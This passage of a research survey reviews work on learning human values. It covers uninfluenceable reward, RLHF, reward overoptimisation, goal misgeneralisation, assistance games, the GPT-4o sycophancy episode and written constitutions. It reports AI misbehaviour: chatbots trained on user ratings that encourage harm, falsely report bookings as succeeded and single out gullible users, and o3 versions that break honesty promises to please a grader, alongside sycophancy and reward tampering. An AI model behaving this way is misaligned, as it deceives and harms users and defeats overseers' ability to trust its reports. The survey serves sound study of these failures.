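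Armstrong and colleagues called a learning process uninfluenceable if the right reward depends only on facts that the machine can't change. This is the safest kind of process, and they showed how to turn any learning process into one. For example, if the programmers tell the machine to maximise whatever reward they put in an envelope an hour from now, the machine can replace their reward with its own. If they instead tell it to maximise the reward they would have written if they had never switched it on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope.

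This solution makes correction harder. Armstrong and colleagues warned that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it is running. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process therefore have to decide a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Those decisions raise MIRI's problems of ontology identification and operator modelling again.

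### Preferences that a machine can change

Assistance games avoid rigging by assuming that *θ* is a fixed fact about the human, so a robot that manipulated her answers would only give itself worse evidence about *θ*. In reality, people's preferences change, and machines can help change them.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues, again including Russell, dropped the assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In their model, *θ* is the person's current state of mind, and the machine's actions can alter it. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first he would rate being shown them at −100, but once the system has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he rates each further showing at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of his ratings as he gives them will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead.

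Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would prevent this but create other problems. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would work to keep him one. It might also pursue his original goal after he had come to hate it. Carroll and colleagues adapt the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would dislike the life once he had it. A system that followed his first wishes would push him into poetry and keep him there.

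They compared eight possible answers to the question of whose judgement should count.

| Whose judgement the machine follows | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | It pays to make her easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Almost any influence is acceptable if she approves afterwards |
| The person's at the start | It can lock in her early preferences or make her unhappy later |
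| The one she would have had without the machine | It can't help her improve on that, and can still influence her badly |
| The person's at each moment, with a ban on changing how her preferences develop | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person's now, with no planning ahead | It can still use clickbait, and it is less capable |
| One that the designers choose as correct | The designers have to know which is correct |
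| Every one she could come to have, each of which must prefer the result to inaction | It may have to do nothing |

The usual way of training language models is closest to the second row, because people judge an answer after reading it. The model can therefore gain by flattering them or hiding information, like the machine that hid its error messages in Lang and colleagues' example.

A ban on all influence would also rule out much of what people want from a tutor or a therapist. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can describe both good and bad influence. The numbers in Bob's example could also describe a pupil who hates practising the violin until a tutor gets him to love it. Many people would approve of the tutor and object to the conspiracy theories, but they would be basing that judgment on something that is not in the reward functions.

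## Experiments on learning what people want

The theorems describe what can go wrong for some person, environment or reward function, but not how often it does. Treating value specification as a learning problem let researchers study this with experiments. They can choose a goal, have a program learn it from behaviour or feedback, and measure how closely the learned goal matches the chosen one.

### Telling mistakes from wishes

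Owain Evans used his FLI grant to study people who act against their own wishes. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) modelled false beliefs and abandoned plans as two causes of this.

They used hyperbolic discounting to explain why people abandon plans. In its simplest form, a reward *d* days away counts for 1/(1 + *d*) of its full value. A person who discounts this way prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 counts as only $55. But she prefers $110 in 31 days, which counts as $3.44, to $100 in 30 days, which counts as $3.23. When the thirtieth day arrives, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

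In an example from Evans and his colleagues, Alice and Beth both like a vegetarian café best, but doughnuts tempt them at close range. Alice takes the shortest route to the café, which passes a doughnut shop, and she goes in. Beth expects to be tempted, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. An observer who allows only for random errors would probably conclude that Alice likes doughnuts best, though this doesn't explain why she didn't go to a nearer branch of the same shop. Their program calculates how well each of many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience and random error explains the route. It can infer that Alice prefers the café, though not by much, since she gave in to the doughnuts.

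They compared the program with human judges in three experiments:

- They told 120 people that the walker knew the town, and showed them earlier trips to the café. These people rated temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of the new route.
- Another 71 people knew nothing about the walker's tastes or knowledge and wrote their own explanations. Their three most common kinds of explanation were also the program's top three, and false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation.
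- Fifty people saw someone choose doughnuts twice and the café once. The program gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the café, and 54% of the judges agreed.

With 50 judges, 54% is too close to an even split to show that most people favour the café. It does show that many people don't assume someone likes best what she chooses most often. The experiments also have no independent record of what the walker wanted, so they measure agreement with human judges rather than accuracy. Evans and colleagues called finding a better standard a priority.

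This work addresses the problem MIRI called operator modelling. It partly supports the 2015 optimism, because a program could distinguish a wish from a mistake using a few short walks. But the program could do this only for the kinds of mistake its designers had described to it, as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

Russell has since worked on another kind of mistake, the kind people make while they are still learning. A new cook who keeps burning the onions probably doesn't like them burnt. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, study how an observer could infer someone's preferences while she is still learning to get what she wants. They prove that some methods can do this under certain assumptions about how she improves, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

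### Learning a reward from comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) needs somebody who can demonstrate the task. People can recognise a good backflip by a one-legged robot, but they can't perform one in its body. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, therefore asked people to judge the machine's behaviour instead. Their method repeats four steps:

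1. The program acts in a game or simulation and records what it does.
2. A person watches two clips, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better. She can also call them equal or impossible to compare.
3. A neural network called the reward model learns to give each moment a score that explains her choices.
4. Reinforcement learning changes the program's behaviour to raise the predicted score, which produces new clips for people to compare.

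The third step uses the noisy-choice model, with *β* equal to 1. If the reward model gives the clips total scores of 3 and 1, the predicted chance that she prefers the first is 88%. Training makes the recorded choices more probable under the model by minimizing a penalty, the negative logarithm of each choice's predicted probability. The penalty is 0.13 if she prefers the first clip and 2.13 if she prefers the second, so a surprising choice changes the network more. The full method also assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time.

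With 700 human comparisons, the programs almost matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks, although they never saw the true score. With 5,500 comparisons, results on seven Atari games were mixed. In *Qbert*, the program never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. The robot learned its backflip from 900 comparisons in less than an hour. Nobody had a formula for a good backflip, so this was a clear success for learning a goal instead of writing one.

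Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and preference learning both look for a hidden reward function that explains a person's choices. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) explains that IRL infers this function from the person's own behaviour, while preference learning infers it from her preferences between examples of the machine's behaviour. Christiano and his colleagues described their preference-learning method as a special case of the assistance game, in which the human can only state preferences. But their program maximises its current estimate of the reward, and nothing in that objective makes it cautious when the estimate is uncertain.

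The method includes a simple form of ambiguity identification. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked people about the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. Disagreement between the models shows that there is a gap in the data, but not whether anyone cares about it. Soares's story of the machine that asks about wind before brains illustrated the same difficulty.

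The timing of the comparisons also mattered. In one set of tests, a computer replaced the human judge and always preferred the clip with the higher true score. When the computer compared clips only at the start of training, the reward model sometimes learned only part of *Pong*. The game-playing program then learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless identical rallies.

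Researchers then applied the method to language models. A model first learns to predict text, then to imitate answers people wrote. Next, people compare different answers to the same request, a reward model learns from their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to write answers that score highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It suits language models because people can often judge an answer they couldn't have written, and the reward model can score many answers nobody has read. By 2022, developers had used it for summaries, question answering and general assistants such as OpenAI's InstructGPT.

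### Quality that rises and then falls

The reward model is a proxy for what people prefer, so by Goodhart's law, a language model that optimises it too hard should eventually give answers people like less. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements were too expensive for the experiment, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and checked the results with the gold one.

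They used reinforcement learning and a simpler method called best-of-*n*, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks its favourite. They measured the amount of optimisation by *d*, the square root of a standard measure (the KL divergence) of how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones. The average gold score was close to

- *d*(*α* − *βd*) for best-of-*n*
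- *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

Here *α* reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and *β* how quickly the proxy's errors catch up. Each method has its own values.

If *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.25, for example, quality under the best-of-*n* formula peaks at 1 when the reward model chooses from about 150 answers. Choosing from 60,000 lowers it to about 0.66, even though the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and his colleagues fitted the formula to data with up to 1,000 answers and then used it to predict the results for up to 60,000, so they did not choose the curve to match a fall they had already seen.

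Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the original language model gave the same result as stopping early. The best amount of optimisation was somewhere in the middle, which is a practical form of the "Goldilocks" result.

Random errors in the reward model would slow improvement, but they wouldn't make quality fall. The fall probably comes from answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the data, the reward model may keep favouring length after it has stopped helping. Hibbard's happiness recogniser fails in the same way, because it keeps rewarding smiles that have no person behind them. The experiment supports MIRI's worry about proxies. It gives less support to the fragility thesis, because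 moderate optimisation brought real gains and the decline was gradual. In the example above, the score would return to zero only if the reward model chose from about 24 million answers.

Gao and colleagues note that their experiment leaves out the difference between what people choose and what they want. They cite a robotic hand from Christiano's work that learned only to *appear* to grasp a ball. The person judging the clips approved of what she saw, just as Soares's operator approves of the false report about the friend.

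*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same curve with methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. It fitted the reinforcement learning formula to these methods, with the language model GPT-4 as the judge. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more data would help. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable quality grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it followed that rule exactly, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would improve it by only 40%. For the smallest reward models, a plain logarithm fitted almost as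 well, but growth would be slow under either rule.

This weakens the hope that the vast record of human behaviour will be enough by itself. However, the theory behind the result assumes that the quality of each answer is unrelated to the quality of the others, so a machine that generalised well between answers might do better. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the rule with human preferences.

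### The wrong goal from the right reward

In those experiments the reward was wrong, but Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that a program can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is right. They used *CoinRun*, a video game in which a character avoids obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When they moved it elsewhere, the program still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

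They found similar results in other games:

- A program that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else.
- A program trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and went to the gem 89% of the time.
- A program earned points for opening chests, each of which needed a key. When keys had been scarce in training but became plentiful, it collected keys it had no use for.

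Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. It is the problem of unforeseen inductions that MIRI illustrated with the parable of the tank detector. The results support MIRI's worry and replace a story of doubtful origin with a repeatable experiment. But "go right" fitted the training levels as well as "get the coin" did, and the program had no information about which was meant. The results therefore don't show that a program can accurately represent what its makers want and still pursue something else.

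Goal misgeneralisation became much less common when the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels. This is encouraging because it suggests that a few well-chosen examples may settle an ambiguity. But Langosco and his colleagues already knew to vary the coin's position, whereas MIRI wanted a machine that could find out for itself what to vary.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) repeats a conjecture that InstructGPT, a larger system, may have learned to be informative when its developers wanted it to be helpful and harmless. It gave competent answers to some questions its developers didn't want it to answer, such as how to commit crimes. But a reward model that scored such answers too highly could produce the same behaviour, so this is weaker evidence than the games.

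More recent work looks for training methods that find the ambiguous cases automatically. Ordinary training maximises the average score, which falls only slightly if a program does badly on a rare kind of level. The alternative is to concentrate on the levels with the most regret, which is the gap between the program's score and the best possible score. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that a program which minimises its worst expected regret can't misgeneralise in this way, while one that roughly maximises its average score can. In simple grid worlds, existing methods based on regret were more robust than ordinary training, though they did not always find the ideal solution. They also need a correct score for every level, which is missing when the goal is human values.

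Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether researchers could predict the wrong goals that programs learn. They trained 108 programs to reach coloured shapes in mazes, most of them on one target and then on another. They then had each program choose between two objects, testing every one of the 276 pairs of 24 objects 100 times.

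Although the training did not cover choices between two objects, the programs chose fairly consistently. A single score for each object predicted which of two the program would choose more often in about 90% of the pairs that Brown and Young had held back. After training on a second target, the programs kept some of their preference for features of the first. If the two targets shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change the final preferences considerably.

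Shape usually mattered more than colour, whereas the program in Langosco's maze followed colour. The feature a program picks up therefore seems to depend on details its designers might not think about. Brown and Young could still use a simple model to predict much of the behaviour from the training history. This result doesn't clearly favour either side, because the programs acquired goals that nobody intended, as MIRI feared, but those goals followed patterns that a designer could learn to anticipate.

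### An assistance game with real people

For several years, researchers tested assistance games only on very small problems, typically with ten or fewer possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house in a version of the video game *Minecraft*, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. They share a score that goes up a point for each correct block and down a point for each wrong one. Russell was again a co-author.

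A standard reinforcement learning method failed. Most of the blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. In AssistanceZero, part of the network predicts the plan and the person's next action, and a search procedure uses those predictions to choose the assistant's actions.

To train the assistant, Laidlaw and his colleagues needed a simulated person. They recorded five people building houses and compared several models with them.

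| Builder | House finished after 3 minutes | After 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 25% | 80% |
| Model that seeks the best score (standard reinforcement learning) | 79% | 99% |
| Model that imitates people | 9% | 41% |
| Model that combines imitation with planning | 26% | 75% |

The score-seeking model was also much worse at predicting people's individual actions. The assumption of a nearly rational actor in the final version of the priorities paper was badly wrong even for people copying a toy house from a visible plan, so MIRI's request for realistic models of the operator looks well justified.

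With the combined model as the builder, AssistanceZero built about 26% of the house and reduced the builder's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant that had learned by imitating a human helper built only 3%. Laidlaw and his colleagues then had real people build the same house alone, with each assistant and with an expert human, in random order. People rated AssistanceZero 3.1 for helpfulness on a five-point scale, the imitating assistant 1.7 and the expert human 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. If AssistanceZero built a wall too high and the person removed one of the extra blocks, it often removed the rest.

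This experiment is good evidence for the 2015 optimism. The assistant learned a goal while helping with it, and it treated a correction as information about what the person wanted. But the house the person wanted never changed, every block was visible, and the person had no off switch for the assistant to disable, so the experiment doesn't test the disagreement about fully updated deference. It also doesn't include a full comparison with RLHF, because people would find it hard to judge single moves such as a step to the left.

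Laidlaw and colleagues suggest a similar game for training chatbots. RLHF usually compares single replies, which gives a chatbot little reason to ask a question whose answer would help later. In their game, one language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would then gain by asking questions and not by fooling the user, though it might still gain by fooling the judge.

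### Inverse reinforcement learning and language models

IRL itself has also returned in work on language models. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) surveys its use in the later stages of training these models. Researchers have used language models to do IRL, too. In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025), a language model uses records of an expert's behaviour to write a reward function as code, which a search procedure then improves. The method recovered accurate rewards in simulated robotics, a grid world and tasks on Android phones.

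FLI's survey had warned that machines which learn ethics from people might be hard to inspect. An engineer can read a reward written as code, and might notice that it counts smiles without checking for a person. This is progress, but readable code can still leave something out, and Sapora and colleagues tested this approach on tasks far simpler than ethics.

### Manipulating users for approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a chatbot learns from its users' ratings instead of paid judges' ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs up or down. They repeatedly trained the chatbot on these ratings in four settings.

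| Setting | The simulated user | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to do something harmful and likes encouragement | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking | Asks for a ticket and can't see that the booking tool has failed | To say the booking succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
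| Politics | Asks questions that reveal an opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the therapy setting, it appeared even when only 2% of users rewarded it. The chatbot learned to identify those users from background hints that they were gullible or too dependent on it, and it behaved well with nearly everyone else. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss the harmful ones.

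The booking setting closely resembles the story of the friend in hiding, because the user approves of a false report. Nudging her out of the trip is a mild case of changing what the operator wants so that she is easier to satisfy. Both results support MIRI's worries, and the chatbot produced them without great intelligence or any plan to take control.

Two attempts to fix the problem had limited success. Adding safety examples to the training data barely reduced the harm, but it improved the chatbot's results on standard safety tests, which could have given its developers false confidence. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations helped more, but sometimes left subtler manipulation in their place. Soares and Fallenstein had predicted something like this when they argued that punishing an agent for tampering with its reward would teach it to deceive.

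Williams and his colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment shows what a chatbot learns from such people but doesn't measure how common they are. They concede that the advice setting is unrealistic, because trying the harmful thing reliably makes the user happy.

Studies with real users suggest the incentive exists. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people gave higher quality ratings to sycophantic answers, which agree with the user at the expense of the truth, and were more willing to use the system again. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) compared an assistant that always echoed its user's beliefs with one that corrected them, and reported that sycophantic models mislead novices on problem-solving tasks.

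Whether RLHF causes sycophancy is less clear. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that studies disagree partly because they count how often a model changes its answer when a user objects. That count depends on both how strongly the objection moves the model and how sure the model was to begin with. Suppose an objection reduces a model's odds of giving the right answer by about two-thirds. A model that was 60% sure falls to 36% and changes its answer, while one that was 95% sure falls only to about 87% and keeps it. The later stages of training mostly change how sure a model is of its answers, so a change in the count need not mean that the model has become more or less sycophantic.

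### Siding with the grader

Language models now also learn from automatic graders, such as programs that check whether code passes its tests. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that pursues high grades behaves the same as one that pursues what its developers intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two apart.

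The researchers gave two copies of a model opposite false beliefs by training them on invented news articles, memos and similar documents. One copy learned that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The documents described what each party wanted but not how any model had behaved, so the copies had no examples to imitate. The researchers used training rather than the simpler method of stating the preferences in the request, because a model told the preferences directly might have recognised a test and given the answer it thought the testers wanted.

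Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest but could finish the task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
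|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version did what it believed the grader wanted in both cases. It was dishonest when it believed only the leadership wanted honesty and honest when it believed only the grader did, so its honesty evidently depended on what it thought would be rewarded.

The team found a similar trend in harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 sided more with the grader against users or developers, though the strength of the trend varied between tests. The versions differed much less in disputes that did not involve the grader. The team also studied gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model. Swapping the grader's wishes with those of another party changed its behaviour by 33 percentage points on average. For versions trained to cheat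 on tests, the change was 86 points.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to MIRI's contraception argument, that a machine may understand what its makers want without being motivated to do it. The model had learned what the leadership wanted but did something else. The result also supports the agenda's warning about agents that pursue the reward signal itself.

Højmark and colleagues measured only coding tasks, and the model did not always recall the planted beliefs. They can't rule out that some feature of the documents made the grader more persuasive. But they also tested the method on models trained to satisfy a known party, and on short programming tasks it identified the right party each time. The o3 versions had no safety training, so the figures don't apply to the model OpenAI released.

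### From small tasks to more capable systems

In most of these experiments, the researchers know the correct answer, such as where the coin is, what the house should look like or which answers the gold model prefers. Nobody has a correct answer of this kind for a person's values, so a method can pass every such test and still rest on a wrong assumption about people. Evans and his colleagues ran into this problem in a study involving three restaurants.

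The tasks also leave out the actions that worried MIRI most. An assistant in *Minecraft* can't stop its user from leaving the game, and a program in a maze can't rewrite its own reward. A small system may do nothing catastrophic only because it is unable to. Gao and his colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for a system that could deliberately manipulate its reward model.

None of the experiments tests ontology identification. In the house experiment, the assistant never discovers that the blocks are made of something else. The diamond-making machine that Soares described eleven years ago is still a thought experiment.

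Failures in small tasks are easier to interpret because they prove that a mechanism exists, though not that it will persist. A system that understood why people put coins in games might not run past one, but it might also become better at telling what its graders want. Researchers can learn more by repeating a test as systems improve, but the few trends so far differ. In Gao's experiment, a language model over-optimised no more than one a fifth of its size, while o3 sided with its grader more as its training went on.

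## What deployed language models show about knowing and following human values

The programs in those experiments had simple goals that researchers chose in advance. Hundreds of millions of people send commercial language models requests about almost anything, and developers want the models to respect values that nobody has fully written down. The models' behaviour is therefore more relevant to the problem MIRI posed in 2014, though it is harder to interpret.

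### Barnett's argument about GPT-4

GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, usually did what people meant by a request and gave sensible answers to moral questions. Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that MIRI's researchers should therefore consider alignment easier than they had before.

Barnett was concerned with a particular version of value specification, which is to produce an explicit function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. This takes more than understanding human values, because a machine that knows what people value might lie about it or stay silent, and then nobody could use its knowledge. GPT-4 gave its judgements to anyone who asked. Barnett expected developers would soon be able to ask a model how good an outcome was and use the answers as an adequate value function. He did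 not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that having such a function would make another machine care about it.

One of Barnett's examples was an old essay by Yudkowsky about a machine that grants wishes. Someone whose mother is in a burning building wishes for her to be further from the centre, and the machine throws her out of the building, because the wish didn't specify that she should be unhurt. Yudkowsky argued that a safe wish would have to include all the judgements the person would make. Barnett thought GPT-4 was already good at extracting such judgements from human data.

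He also quoted MIRI to show that it had expected this to be hard. Soares had written in his report on value learning that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares said the first difficulty was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Arbital's page on fully updated deference described an ideal function that would take a physical description of the universe and return its true value. For a superintelligence, such a function would probably solve "the whole problem".

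Barnett guessed that MIRI had wrongly expected machines to understand language only just before they overtook people, which would be too late to use that understanding for alignment. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised someone else's remark that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. Rob Bensinger, who worked on MIRI's publications, acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected GPT-4's skill with language so early, and that this had changed some of their views.

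### The replies from MIRI

Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger replied that Barnett had misunderstood which part of the problem they thought was hard. Yudkowsky wrote that since 1996 he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thought the hard part was making it prefer those outcomes, and that the complexity of human values mattered because a complicated target is harder to put into a machine's preferences than a simple one. In his view, progress on moral prediction might be needed but was never the main obstacle, and he compared it to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine.

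Bensinger explained why beliefs might be easier to get right than preferences. A machine that reasons badly about one subject will probably reason badly about others, so many kinds of training will penalize its errors. Nothing similar corrects its preferences. Suppose engineers want a machine that values diamonds, but the one they build comes to value calculating digits of pi. If it believes that making diamonds will help it do this, perhaps because its programmers want diamonds, it will make them as diligently as the intended machine would, and training won't distinguish between the two.

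A reader objected that designers choose what to penalise in training, so they can penalise bad conduct as much as bad predictions. This is true of conduct that the designers can see and judge, but Bensinger's pi machine behaves well throughout its training, so they would have no bad conduct to penalise.

Soares's reply addressed Barnett's value function more directly. He recalled predicting, in late 2021 or early 2022, that ethical questions would be no harder for language models than other questions, so GPT-4's answers did not surprise him. But he doubted that anything safe to maximise could be derived from what people approve of. People can judge everyday cases, but a powerful machine searching for the highest-rated outcome would reach cases far outside their experience, including some that only looked good.

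The two men also meant different things by human values. Barnett's function reproduces what ordinary people would say about an outcome. Soares had in mind what people would want, after long reflection, from a very strange future, which they can't just report when asked. He guessed that choosing the right target was less than a fifth of the problem. He thought an indirect goal such as "do what I mean" would probably deal with that part, and that most of the difficulty lay in directing a machine at any chosen target.

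Barnett thought this set a higher standard than MIRI's older writing had. The essay on wishes was about judgements already in a person's brain. Yudkowsky had also written more recently that when he called alignment difficult, he meant building a machine that would not kill everyone, not matching human values exactly.

Another participant pointed out that a short program could also find out what is good by dialling a random phone number and asking whoever answered, though nobody thinks this would solve the problem. A defender of Barnett replied that engineers could build a language model into the machine, where it would have the full context of every decision and answer quickly enough to be useful. That is an advantage over the telephone, but engineers would still have to get the machine to consult the model and act on its answers.

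### What the 2014 and 2015 documents support

The agenda supports MIRI on the main point. Its contraception example already distinguished understanding a goal from pursuing it, and Soares drew the same distinction in the abstract of his 2015 report. Anyone who thinks MIRI expected superintelligent machines to misunderstand people has misread these documents, and Barnett explicitly said he was not claiming that MIRI expected this.

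But Barnett is right that MIRI treated specification as a serious, separate difficulty. Much of Soares's report is about machines that learn the wrong concept, or that ask whether wind matters to human happiness before asking whether brains do. A current chatbot can recognize that the question about brains should come first, and can explain why a smiling figure with no brain is not a happy person. Training on large amounts of human writing has largely solved these problems for ordinary cases.

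Researchers still disagree about whether a judgement that is reliable in ordinary cases stays reliable when a machine maximises it. A language model that rates outcomes is a much better version of Hibbard's happiness recogniser, but a powerful optimiser could still search for bad outcomes that the model rates highly. Gao and colleagues measured a mild form of this problem. GPT-4 was therefore good evidence that machines can acquire moral common sense, but it did little to show that maximising this common sense is safe.

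A year later, Barnett restated his main idea without MIRI's framing. He wrote that around 2015, many people who worried about AI imagined a system that would be given a goal and pursue it rigidly to its logical extreme, whereas language models usually do what their users intend. This claim is easier to test because it is about what models do.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI gives its explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

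OpenAI trains ChatGPT using a combination of reward signals that score its answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, for example, that an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If users' ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, at 7.4 to 6.6. If they make up half, the flattering answer scores higher, at 7.5 to 6.5. The flattering answer comes out ahead once users' ratings count for more than a third of the total, even though neither signal has changed.

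OpenAI's tests before the release generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But OpenAI uses thumbs-up ratings as one of the measures in such trials, and it had just trained the model to raise them. If people rate flattery highly, a more flattering model will do better in the trial. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users.

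Soares had predicted that designers who overlooked a dimension of value in training would also overlook it in testing. OpenAI made a slightly different mistake. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, and the company had published guidelines directing its models to avoid it, but no test in the release process measured it. The staff's knowledge of the problem did not ensure that avoiding sycophancy had enough influence on training or testing.

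This was a proxy failure on a large scale. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and acknowledged that a single default personality could not suit so many people in so many cultures. This raises, in practice, the question of whose values a machine should follow.

The failure was also brief. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. It then added tests for sycophancy and said it would block future releases over such problems. The episode supports Grace's argument that people can correct a system's faulty values while they still control it. But flattery is easy to spot in a model's answers, and a fault that users liked and could not see might have lasted much longer.

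### Values written in prose

The guidelines that discouraged sycophancy are in the Model Spec, a public document in which OpenAI describes in ordinary English how its models should behave. Anthropic published a long constitution for its Claude models in 2026. In it, Anthropic gives reasons for much of what it asks of Claude and relies more on judgement than on fixed rules. Anthropic does not try to define goodness, and generally uses words such as "good" and "ethical" in their normal sense.

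Developers have to turn a text like this into training before it can shape a model's behaviour. They can do this in several ways:

- The model writes an answer, criticises it using a written principle and then improves it. Developers train the model on the improved answers. Anthropic introduced this method in 2022 as part of what it called constitutional AI.
- A model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principles better. These choices train a reward model, as human choices do in RLHF.
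- The model writes conversations and other material based on the text, and developers add these to its training data.
- Developers take the text into account when they decide what to reward. OpenAI does this with the Model Spec, along with whether answers are correct, helpful and safe.

This combines specification with learning. People write down what they want, but the text works only because the model has already learned from human writing what a word like "honest" means. Further training then determines how much the text affects the model's behaviour. Anyone can read the text and compare it with what the model does, which they can't do with a reward function hidden in a neural network. But a model may not have the values its developers wrote down, as OpenAI found with its sycophantic update.

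Neither programme clearly foresaw this approach, though both came close. In their legal example, Russell and his co-authors noted that a machine may lack the background values of the people who apply the law. Language models have at least a working knowledge of those values, so prose can guide them as it could not have guided the machines of 2015. The priorities paper also suggested taking inspiration from how humans acquire ethical values, and parents do explain right and wrong to their children in words. Its first suggestion, inverse reinforcement learning, has much less in common with a constitution.

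In his 2017 talk, Soares said people often asked him why engineers could not just tell a machine to follow some moral precept. He argued against this, saying that safety-critical software needs precision and that engineers should begin with goals of limited scope. But he also said that the better a system is at learning values, the less precise its designers need to be, and a constitution for a language model relies on this.

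In an earlier essay, Bensinger had raised a related objection to telling a simple machine to adopt good values once it is clever enough to understand them. The programmers would have to write that instruction in code, and the machine would not yet have any representation of what they mean by "good". A language model has learned roughly what they mean, which removes part of the objection, but its developers still have to make it act on the instruction.

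Anthropic has also studied the values Claude expresses in use. "Values in the Wild" (2025) used a language model to analyse about 308,000 anonymised conversations and found 3,307 distinct values in Claude's answers. Many of the most common values, such as professionalism and transparency, suited the work of an assistant. Claude strongly resisted a user's values in about 3% of the conversations, typically when the user wanted something unethical. A few answers expressed values such as dominance, and the researchers thought these probably came from conversations in which users had bypassed Claude's safeguards.

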